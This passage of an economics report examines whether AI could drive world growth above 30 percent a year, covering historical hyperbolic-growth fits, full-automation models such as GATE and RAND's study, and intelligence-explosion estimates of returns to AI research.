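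Economists also have trouble explaining why growth should be steady. Robert Solow's standard model from the 1950s produces a constant growth rate only because it assumes, without explaining why, that technology and labour grow at constant rates. In many later models of how technology advances, growth is steady only if one parameter has exactly the right value. Otherwise, growth speeds up or dies away. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that incomes grew steadily because a growing population supplied just enough extra researchers to offset the rising difficulty of research. If so, growth should slow this century as population growth slows, unless something replaces the missing researchers.

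Machines that replaced workers would let investment increase the supply of labour again, and some of them could do research. Davidson argues that this would restore the old feedback between output and labour, with AI systems in the place of children, and that growth should then accelerate as it did before 1880. On this view, the slow growth since then is not evidence against a future acceleration, because investment could not increase the supply of labour during that time.

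Davidson put the chance that AI able to do this would arrive by 2100 at more than 30 percent. If it did arrive, he put the chance that it would cause explosive growth at more than one third. Multiplying the two gives his main figure, a chance of more than 10 percent that growth exceeds 30 percent a year at some time this century. That figure is a lower bound, and his own estimate elsewhere in the report is about 30 percent.

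These figures cover almost eighty years, and Davidson placed little of the probability early in that period. He thought explosive growth would probably appear first in some large sector of the economy, and he saw no clear sign of that in 2021, so he was somewhat sceptical that it would occur within two decades. His estimate of the probability that such AI arrives is five years old and would probably be higher today, but the other factor, whether such AI would produce 30 percent growth, doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves.

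### Weak data and few accelerations

The most common criticism of the long-run case is that the ancient figures are unreliable. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues, whose error ranges Roodman uses, put the uncertainty of population estimates at plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for AD 1 and 25 percent for 1700. Output figures are even less reliable, because those before 1500 are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person.

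Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, thinks the data are compatible with a much simpler history, in which growth was slow and roughly constant for thousands of years after farming spread, then rose once, gradually, between about 1500 and 1900. He also doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before the industrial revolution. The table at the start of this section partly supports his view, since estimated growth was lower in the first thousand years AD than in the five thousand years before. Davidson accepts that true growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600, which would remove much of the evidence for a feedback operating throughout history.

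Errors in the old figures have little effect on the forecast, because any positive average acceleration eventually leads to infinity, and nobody doubts that growth was once far slower than it is now. But the forecast depends on including the old figures. When Davidson refitted the model to shorter records, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50 percent if the data began in 1300 or earlier. It did not if the data began in 1600, because the slowdown of recent decades then carried more weight.

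A single gradual rise wouldn't rule out another one, but it would leave very few cases to generalise from. Most historians would recognise only two accelerations, farming and industry, and having 35 data points doesn't add to that number. With so few cases, the rule of succession gives very different probabilities of another acceleration depending on how we divide the past. If we divide the past 12,000 years into 750 blocks of sixteen years, two of which contained the start of an acceleration, the rule gives 3/752, or 0.4 percent, for the next sixteen years. If we count doublings of world output instead of years, there have been about 15.5 since 10,000 BC. At 3 percent growth, the next sixteen years will bring about 0.7 of a doubling, and the rule then gives about 12 percent.

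Counting by doublings makes sense if a larger economy produces more inventions, which is disputed. Both figures also refer only to the start of an acceleration. The industrial revolution began in the eighteenth century, but world growth did not average 3 percent until after 1950. If the next acceleration were that slow, it could begin now and annual growth could still be far below 30 percent in 2042.

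Benjamin Jones, an economist who has written with Charles Jones on AI and growth, raised a different objection when he reviewed Davidson's report. He accepts that growth accelerated greatly but doubts that a past tenfold rise makes another one likely. The ratio depends on which early growth rate one chooses. If growth was once 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was often zero, the ratio is infinite. In either case, the increase is about 3 percentage points. Jones therefore sees a historical precedent for a rise of 3 points but none for a rise of nearly 30.

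Davidson replied with an imagined conversation between two economists in 1600. One correctly suggests that growth, having risen tenfold to 0.3 percent, might rise tenfold again. The other answers that it has only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points and that 3 percent would be absurd. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that societies sustained through several doublings of output, which excludes rates close to zero and gives the ratio a definite value.

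The reply shows that counting in percentage points would once have misled a forecaster, but not that ratios are the right measure. Ratios are the natural measure in a hyperbolic model, where the growth rate doubles each time output grows by a fixed multiple. Someone who doubts that model, as Garfinkel does, has no particular reason to prefer them.

Jones also noted that 25 years of 30 percent growth would make incomes roughly a thousand times higher, whereas American income per head today is only about a hundred times the level at which people starve. Davidson answered that much of this growth would not need new kinds of goods. Average output per head was about $10,000 a year and some people consumed more than $1 million, so raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, equal to about 18 years of 30 percent growth. The world would still have to produce a hundred times as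 much of what rich people buy, and the supply of some of it, such as well-placed land, cannot grow. This exchange matters less for a single 30 percent year, which adds only about as much output as nine ordinary ones. Jones's other doubts, about political resistance and tasks that machines do badly, apply to a single year as well.

### Putting a date on another acceleration

The table shows how far the date can move across Roodman's own variations, which use the same underlying history. Each date is the median year in which output, or population in the last row, becomes infinite.

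| Data used in the model | Median year |
|---|---|
| Preferred version, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |
| All output figures lowered in line with their uncertainty | 2050 |
| All output figures raised in line with their uncertainty | 2043 |
| Record extended back to 1 million BC | 2041 |
| Every year after 1950 instead of every tenth | 2073 |
| Record ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

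Using annual rather than ten-yearly figures after 1950 changes the projected date of infinite output by 26 years, far more than large errors in the ancient data do. Adding nineteen years of data to the version that ends in 2000 delays that date by sixteen years, from 2031 to 2047, so the forecast event came only three years closer. Cruder extrapolations have already failed. For example, a hyperbola on which growth is 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent in 1950 reaches 30 percent in about 2005.

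Davidson built a variant that starts from actual recent growth instead of the 7 percent implied by Roodman's equation. Its median date for the first 30 percent year is 2082, almost forty years later than in the original, and the 80 percent range runs from 2035 to 2870. When he also gave older data less weight, the median moved to about 2090, with a 10 percent chance by 2040. Correcting the starting point therefore reduces the probability of a 30 percent year before 2043 from almost 50 percent to a little over 10 percent.

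Even the lower figure assumes that the old feedback still operates, at least weakly. If the demographic transition ended it, the date of the next acceleration depends on when machines can replace workers. Output figures from the Middle Ages contain no information about that timing or about how quickly growth would rise afterwards. In the old feedback, each new worker took most of two decades to grow up, whereas a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it.

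## The case for a surge from machines that replace labour

The main theoretical argument for growth of more than 30 percent in a year is that companies could use chips, motors and software to build replacements for human workers far faster than people can raise children to working age. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Trammell and Korinek share this reasoning, which has five steps.

1. Labour is the most important input to production, and investment cannot yet increase its supply.
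2. AI and robots become able to do nearly all the work that production requires.
3. Companies can then enlarge the workforce by investing, since they can manufacture the hardware and copy the software.
4. A machine worker costs little compared with what it produces, and the owners reinvest much of the proceeds.
5. Land, energy and minerals do not run short before growth has become very fast.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the third step distinguishes AI from other valuable inventions. For example, they would not expect fusion reactors to cause explosive growth, because investment can already expand the energy supply.

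Computing power already grows far faster than the human workforce. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If software matched the brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, or 130 percent growth a year, while the human workforce grows by about 1 percent a year. But ten million is very few next to a world workforce of more than three billion, and part of the growth in capacity came from spending a rising share of income on chips, which cannot continue indefinitely.

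Natural resources are far from limiting growth. Their owners receive less than 5 percent of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. Raising output by 30 percent in a single year would require at most about 30 percent more land, energy and minerals than the year before. The size of a surge therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, the cost of machine workers and the share of output that people reinvest.

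### Three routes to growth above 30 percent

Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways in which machine workers could produce explosive growth. One is increasing returns to scale. If the machines also do research, growth keeps accelerating whenever

r + d > 1.

Here r, the returns to research, is the percentage gain in technology from one percent more cumulative research effort, and d is the returns to scale on everything that investment can expand. A study of American productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues puts r at about 0.32, so d only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling all the machines would have to raise output by just over 60 percent. The condition is easy to meet, but meeting it doesn't determine when growth would surge, since accelerating growth can remain slow for decades.

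Another route is a one-off jump. Suppose machines take over all tasks except a fraction f, and can do practically unlimited amounts of the tasks they take over. The economy's other resources move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/f times as much as before. Output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

The substitution parameter ρ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, and it is negative when every task is essential. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is multiplied by 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that remain. If a tenth of tasks remain, output becomes 100 times as large. With σ at one third and a quarter of tasks remaining, output becomes eight times as large.

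Whether a 30 percent year occurs then depends on how fast the change happens. A hundredfold gain spread evenly over less than about 17 years means growth above 30 percent a year, as does an eightfold gain spread over less than eight years. An uneven spread makes a fast year more likely. If machines take over a constant number of tasks each year, most of the gain comes at the end, when they take over the last slow tasks.

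Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their three arguments, partly because the supply of machine work would be limited. If AI added only nine times the existing human effort to each task, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. They estimate that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers, too few to add much to human effort.

In the remaining route, machine workers multiply because each year's output pays for more of them. This requires neither new ideas nor a sudden wave of automation, and a short calculation gives the growth rate.

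### Growth under full automation

Let K be the value of all machines, including computers, robots, factories and power stations. When machines can do every task, twice as many machines produce twice as much, so yearly output is

Y = qK,

where q is output per unit of capital. People invest a share s of output in new machines, and a share δ of the existing ones wears out each year. The stock of machines therefore changes by

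sY − δK = (sq − δ)K.

As long as q stays constant, output grows at the same rate as the stock of machines:

g = sq − δ.

Today the world's capital is worth roughly three years of output, so q is about 0.33. About a quarter of output goes into investment, and about 5 percent of capital wears out each year. With these values, g is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3 percent. Full automation would let growth continue without more workers or better technology, but on its own it would leave the growth rate about where it is now.

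| Share invested (s) | Output per unit of capital (q) | Depreciation (δ) | Growth (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 5% | 12% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 5% | 28% |
| 25% | 0.7 | 5% | 13% |
| 56% | 0.5 | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 5% | 30% |
| 25% | 1.4 | 5% | 30% |

At today's q, growth would stay below 30 percent even if people invested everything and consumed nothing. Doubling the share of output invested to 50 percent and raising q to 0.7 would bring growth to just 30 percent. If machines also wore out twice as fast, growth would be only 25 percent.

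The row with 18 percent growth comes from a 2024 model by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh. Latham-Proença (2026) uses that rate as a benchmark for full automation in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note from the funder Coefficient Giving. Latham-Proença does not try to calculate the rate from its parts, because there is no credible estimate of q for an economy of robots, data centres, mines and the machinery that makes them. The standard theory establishes that full automation could sustain growth without more human workers, but whether that growth would be 3 percent or 30 percent depends on q, which is unknown.

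Trammell and Korinek interpret q as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If better technology keeps raising q, growth accelerates, and the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. A fixed input such as land would slow this. If land earns 5 percent of income, long-run growth settles at 20 times the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), or 20 percent a year when TFP grows by 1 percent. When people do the work and capital earns a third of income, the multiple is only 1.5.

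But the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate. If q starts at 0.33 and the invested share, s, stays at 25 percent, output grows by about 4 percent in the first year of full automation and by about 5 percent sixteen years later. For output to grow by 30 percent in a single year before 2043, q and s would have to rise quickly, and long-run results are little evidence of whether they would.

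### What could raise investment and output per machine

People would have a strong reason to invest more. Trammell and Korinek show that in the simplest fully automated economy, the interest rate before depreciation equals q, so savers could earn 50 percent or more a year. Income would also shift from wages to profits, and people who live mainly on profits tend to save more. But people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, and saving would fall if retired people owned most of the capital and were spending it.

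In Korinek and Suh's model, households weigh these motives, and long-run growth is

g = (q − δ − impatience) / η.

Impatience is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they grow richer. Latham-Proença lists q = 0.5, δ = 0.10, impatience = 0.04 and η = 2. These values give 18 percent growth, with 56 percent of output invested. Growth of 30 percent would require a q of 0.74 if the other values stayed the same. Even the 18 percent result relies on a rate of investment that the world as a whole has never approached. China invested a little under half of its output at the height of its boom.

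Cheap machine workers could raise q in several ways. A factory that now closes at night could run around the clock and produce more from the same building. New factories and power stations would cost less, since wages are much of the cost of building them. Better technology would also raise each machine's output.

Erdil and Besiroglu express the same condition as a maximum price for a machine worker. They use American figures from 2019, with 180 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output, and assume that technology does not improve. If depreciation is small, growth exceeds 30 percent when a machine worker costs less than

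$150,000 × s^(10/7).

With a fifth of output going into investment, this limit is about $15,000, which is also their estimate of the cost of enough computing to match a human brain. If 30 percent of the machines wore out each year, the required investment would double to two fifths of output. At a price of $15,000, their formula gives a q of about 1.5, more than four times today's value.

This figure is probably too favourable. It assumes a $30,000 chip that uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years and does the work of about 1.6 brains. That comes to roughly $37,500 per machine worker over the chip's life, so $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year. At $37,500, q falls to 0.8. Falling prices could make up for this, since Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. They also mention an estimate of the brain's computing power ten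 times the one they use, and under that estimate explosive growth looks unlikely at the prices of the time.

Robot bodies may matter more, because the estimate covers only computing. Adding a $30,000 robot to the original $15,000 of computing lowers q, the annual output per dollar of capital, to 0.7. Adding a $100,000 robot instead, about the price of a current industrial one, lowers q to 0.36, close to today's value. With 10 percent depreciation, a 30 percent growth rate would require investing 57 percent of output with the cheaper robot and more than all of output with the more expensive one.

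Other estimates of what robots could earn are much higher. In an example from AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot works day and night in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. It pays for itself in six weeks and would earn almost nine times its price in a year. But this is one of the first robots, entering an economy with high wages and plenty of tools and buildings. A billion robots would compete with each other for work and need tools and buildings of their own, so the average return, which q measures, would be far lower.

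Another objection concerns what the extra output would consist of. When the human population doubles, twice as many people buy food and housing, but machine workers buy nothing for themselves, so existing people would have to consume much more each. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this objection and think it would make explosive growth considerably harder if AI could not speed up research. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times without any new kinds of goods.

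### Epoch's GATE model

The calculations so far use assumed values for the invested share and the degree of automation. In Epoch AI's larger simulation, described in *GATE* (2025), each affects the other. Investment pays for chips and research into better hardware and software. The resulting computing power determines the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each of those tasks. These workers raise output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

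In *GATE*, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Rapid expansion costs extra, so the planner cannot build everything at once. Tasks are complements, and the default substitution parameter ρ is −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6. Technology outside AI does not improve. The default version also assumes, rather than shows, that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, and that the planner knows how much is needed.

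Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in their default simulation can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more.

These percentages depend on how fast tasks are automated. Suppose AI already does half of all tasks in practically unlimited amounts, people move freely to the other half, and labour's share of income is 60 percent. With ρ at −0.65, automating another eight percentage points of tasks within a year raises output by about 30 percent, before anyone builds more factories. Automating only one more point in that year raises it by 3 percent. Latham-Proença links each level of automation to a growth rate by interpolating between 2 percent growth today and 18 percent under full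 automation, and gets only 7.7 percent growth when machines have taken over half of the work that people do now. So AI could automate half the world's tasks over several decades without output growing 30 percent in any single year.

Potlogea and Ho also tested a version with three added frictions. In this version, investors expect only part of the true benefit from AI research, they see an even chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and workers whose tasks are automated never move to other tasks. With these frictions, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still passes 30 percent around full automation.

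The default simulation has already failed in two respects. It predicts world growth of 23 percent in 2027, while the IMF forecasts 3.4 percent. Potlogea and Ho themselves called the 23 percent figure far too aggressive to be plausible. The simulation also puts optimal AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of GWP. OpenAI's Stargate project, among the largest investment plans at the time, came to $500 billion, one fiftieth of that amount.

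Potlogea and Ho defend the simulation as a guide to general conclusions, not exact forecasts. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so a very large investment could pay off if it brought full automation forward. Real investors may spend less than in the simulation because they capture only part of the benefit, fear regulation or taxes, or doubt that AI can do physical work. Including the first two factors lowers the simulation's initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of GWP, which is still far more than investors spend now. Potlogea and Ho admit they cannot fully explain the difference.

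They also note criticism of the model from both sides. It leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the difficulty of building robots and the market power of AI companies, all of which would reduce growth. It also leaves out productivity gains outside AI and the possibility that AI software rapidly improves itself, which would increase growth. They worry that adding more and more bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give a particular answer.

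The failed investment forecast undermines the model's dates more than its account of how automation affects output. In the simulation, automation comes early because the planner spends trillions on it. If investors spend much less, automation comes later, but a given amount of it could still raise output just as much. The defence also addresses only extreme views, such as the view that growth above 30 percent by 2100 has less than a 1 percent chance. Someone who expects such growth in the 2060s could accept the whole defence and still bet against Barnett.

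Even people who assume broad automation disagree widely about the odds of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put them at about even and call estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent after AI automates the vast majority of today's tasks. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent and thought any such growth would probably be near the low end of the explosive range.

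### RAND's much lower average

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, projects much slower growth, although it also allows for AI replacing workers completely. It compares two scenarios for an advanced economy, using mostly American data. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job, including research, and companies can make more of them by buying computers. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, varying the most uncertain assumptions.

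Growth averages 5.8 percent a year in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World, a mean difference of 3.8 percentage points and a median difference of 2.6. By 2045 Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, and in some runs several orders of magnitude larger. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grows faster, because the AI agents are too few and too inefficient to make up for what the assisted researchers achieve.

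| | *GATE*, default version | Sytsma, Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can do | More tasks as computing power grows | Any job from the start |
| How the model sets AI investment | A planner responds to expected returns | A fixed share of output in each run |
| Share of output invested in AI | 24% at the start | 0.3% to 10% |
| Main growth figure | 23% in 2027 | 5.8% average over twenty years |

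The main limit in Agent World is the number of AI agents. They can replace people in every job, so tasks that only people can do don't explain the lower figure. Each agent does the work of between one and ten people. Sytsma found that the differences between runs depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing hardware can support, which varies a thousandfold across the runs, and on the share of output invested in that hardware.

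The lowest investment share, 0.3 percent, roughly matches actual spending in 2025, and even the highest is less than half the share that the planner in *GATE* chooses. Investment in ordinary capital also stays between 20 and 30 percent of output. People in Agent World therefore do not invest more when returns rise, although high returns are the main reason to expect a surge in investment. *GATE* makes the opposite simplification, because its planner responds to high returns with far more money than real investors have.

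A low average over twenty years is also compatible with 30 percent growth in a single year near the end of the period. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for seventeen years and by 30 percent a year for the last three would average 5.8 percent, the same as the mean for Agent World.

Some of Sytsma's runs follow such a path. Where AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, growth by 2045 is far higher than in Tool World. The study gives the difference as more than 15 percentage points in one place, at least 25 in another and more than 30 in a third. The largest figure would put growth above 30 percent, but probably too late to meet Barnett's deadline. In these runs TFP growth declines until about 2040 because new ideas become harder to find, and recovers only after 2042, when there are enough AI researchers to offset this.

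## The case for a surge from automated research

Some researchers expect AI to speed up technological progress much earlier than in Sytsma's simulations, because AI may take over research on AI before most other work. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. The better machine could design one better still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

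### A one-line model of AI that improves AI

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how many AI workers a fixed set of chips can run. If AI does all the research that improves S, the simplest model is

dS/dt = S^(1−β),

which makes the growth rate of S equal to S^(−β). Better software means more AI researchers, which lowers β. Later discoveries are harder than early ones, which raises it. In the table, S starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year.

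| β | Path of S | S after 18 months | Growth rate after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Growth fades towards zero | 3.1 | 57% |
| 0 | Growth stays constant | 4.5 | 100% |
| −0.5 | Growth accelerates, and S is infinite after two years | 16 | 400% |

In World Commerce Review, Davidson and co-authors trace this approach to a 2019 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

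Researchers estimate β by measuring the two forces separately. Doubling the research workforce multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, and each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^φ because the remaining ideas are harder. When AI does the research, the workforce grows in proportion to S, so β = φ − λ. The returns to research, r, equal λ / φ. If r is above 1, doubling cumulative research more than doubles the quality of the software, and progress accelerates.

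### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Estimates of r differ greatly between technologies. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the density of computer chips grew by about 35 percent a year for four decades while research effort grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of about 5. Their estimate for American productivity is much lower, at 0.32, so a 1 percent gain takes about 3 percent more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates r for AI software and compares the result with earlier estimates.

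| Technology | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5 | |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| American productivity as a whole | 0.32 | |

The figure for chips counts all research spending, including laboratories and equipment. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lowers it to about 3 to count only researchers' work. It then roughly doubles the estimate because better chips also allow more capable AI to be trained, and lowers it to about 4 because researchers find the easiest improvements first. It also allows for a further, unspecified reduction because chips may be approaching physical limits. All of these values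 are well above 1, whereas the range for software mostly includes values above and below 1.

### The condition for explosive growth

AI could also speed up research on chips and on all other technology, and the extra output could pay for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these feedback loops in a single model. With their estimates of the returns to research, growth becomes hyperbolic if

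1·f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A + f_Y > 1.

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs in one part of the economy:

- f_S in research on AI software
- f_H in research on computer hardware
- f_A in research on all other technology
- f_Y in the production of goods and services.

The left side is the number of further doublings of the AI workforce that one doubling causes. Doubling the number of AI workers raises effective effort in software research by f_S doublings, which improves software by 1 × f_S doublings. Chips improve by 5 × f_H doublings. Both improvements let the economy run more AI workers. The other two terms raise output, which pays for more chips. AI workers in production add f_Y doublings of output, and better general technology adds 0.53 × f_A. The 0.53 is the return of 0.32 divided by labour's 60 percent share of income, because better technology also leads people to build more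 ordinary capital. If the total is above 1, each doubling causes more than one further doubling.

If AI performs the same share f of tasks in all four areas, the left side is (1 + 5 + 0.53 + 1) × f, or 7.53 × f, which exceeds 1 once f passes about 13 percent. If AI instead does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other three areas, the total is 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or 1.33. Hardware research has by far the largest weight, so AI could reach the threshold by doing a fifth of that research and nothing else. Fully automating production alone gives exactly 1, which matches the steady growth in the simple model of machine workers.

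Growth responds weakly to automation at first and then very strongly. Davidson and co-authors calculate that AI would have to perform 8 percent of tasks everywhere to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Although 8 percent is most of the way to the threshold, the world economy would then grow by only about 6 percent a year, far below 30 percent.

The threshold is so low partly because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, which excludes weak links. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still become explosive with an elasticity below 1, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

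### A singularity in six years

The second example is also the paper's main simulation. With AI doing all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output becomes infinite. Growth would pass 30 percent before then. On that schedule, AI could take over software research as late as about 2036 and still produce a year of more than 30 percent growth in time for Barnett to win.

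Davidson and co-authors call the simulation an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation. It leaves out weak links and uses investment rates of 41 and 25 percent of output, which they describe as unrealistic. Total investment today is about a quarter of world output. The simulation also starts from recent trends in AI, in which software and chips improve many times faster than the rest of the economy. This fast start is a large part of why the simulated date is early.

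As in other hyperbolic models, an economy can meet the condition long before its growth surges. Davidson and co-authors note that an economy just above the threshold may need many decades to reach the singularity, so it could meet the condition in 2030 and still be growing at an ordinary rate in 2042.

### The dispute over returns to software research

The software loop could be the fastest, since a company can deploy better software without building a factory. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how quickly it could run if AI did all the research. The team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They average estimates from three fields of AI to get a λ of 1.40 and a φ of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next doubling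 takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

Tadepalli's lower estimate of r is 1.07. The efficiency of running AI models has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold, so efficiency doubles only slightly more often than research effort. If λ is 1, the calculation used by Chan and colleagues then gives a tenfold speed-up after seven and a half years. By that time, software efficiency would have doubled 51 times, to about two quadrillion times its starting level. Software would almost certainly reach physical limits first. With the higher estimates, a tenfold speed-up requires only about a 360-fold improvement. An r barely above 1 therefore meets the mathematical condition for an explosion but would not produce much acceleration in practice.

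Tadepalli also argues that AI has to become capable of new kinds of research, not just more efficient, because a thousand mediocre researchers may never match one excellent one. Otherwise, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If AI gains new abilities without becoming more efficient, companies have to spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion requires both kinds of progress to have returns above 1.

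Tadepalli estimates progress in capability from the length of tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before, given how working time divides between short and long tasks. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold, so efficiency is a more likely obstacle than capability.

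In 49 percent of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs, both returns exceed 1. Tadepalli warns that the historical data are too noisy to treat this share as the probability of an explosion. The share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest, and existing estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten.

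Forethought also estimates about a 50 percent chance that the software loop accelerates by itself. Its estimates are about 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production by robots, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. Daniel Eth and Davidson were more confident about the software loop. In a paper published by Forethought, they concluded that software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows.

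These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that software and computing power grew together, so researchers may have credited software with gains that came from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. The size of the research workforce is uncertain because some studies just count published authors. The sources also overlap. Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a study that Tadepalli also lists, and Davidson co-wrote several of the papers on the subject.

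### Chips and time as limits on research

Automated researchers need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. If experiments are essential, adding researchers without adding chips mainly produces more untested ideas. Data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 give an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power of about 2.6 if one counts raw computing power, which would let more thinking replace experiments. The estimate falls to about zero, which would rule out that replacement, if one counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models.

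The second measure would rule out an explosion through software alone. More efficient software reduces the compute an experiment needs, but it also lets companies train larger models, which need larger experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. The limit would also be less severe if the supply of chips kept growing, which depends on how fast companies can build factories and power stations.

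Some steps also take time regardless of how many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the usual equations leave out this delay by letting each improvement speed up research immediately. But a system has to design, train and test its successor before the next round can begin. If every round takes at least some fixed time, AI can improve faster than exponentially, but its capability cannot become infinite at a finite date. Growth of 30 percent in a year does not require that, so the objection casts more doubt on the dates these models predict than on the general case for fast growth.

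In a paper on these feedback loops, summarized by the evaluation group METR (2026), two METR researchers and seven other economists list shortages of data, chips and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last. They do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their numerical estimates as very loose.

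### How much AI research is already automatic

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

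Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent that involved launching them, and 25 percent that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives the same report's rates for communication (69 percent), analysis (58 percent) and building research infrastructure (43 percent).

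The 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. It cannot be used as f_S in the explosion condition, because f_S is AI's share of all software research, including decisions about what to study. OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Researchers working on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant.

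An Anthropic figure is a closer measure of f_S. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If the August share applied to all software research and AI did no other research, the left side of the condition would be 0.26. To reach the threshold, AI would also have to do about 15 percent of hardware research.

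The effect on the speed of research is harder to measure. In August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, but OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than this ratio suggests, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit it. In a later survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this answer implies that the researcher thought the agents raised output by about two thirds. That is a large gain for tools that most researchers used only modestly in January, but far less than a tenfold speed-up.

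OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate recent trends and find that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Either date would leave more than a decade for the effects to reach the wider economy before 2043.

### From better AI to higher output

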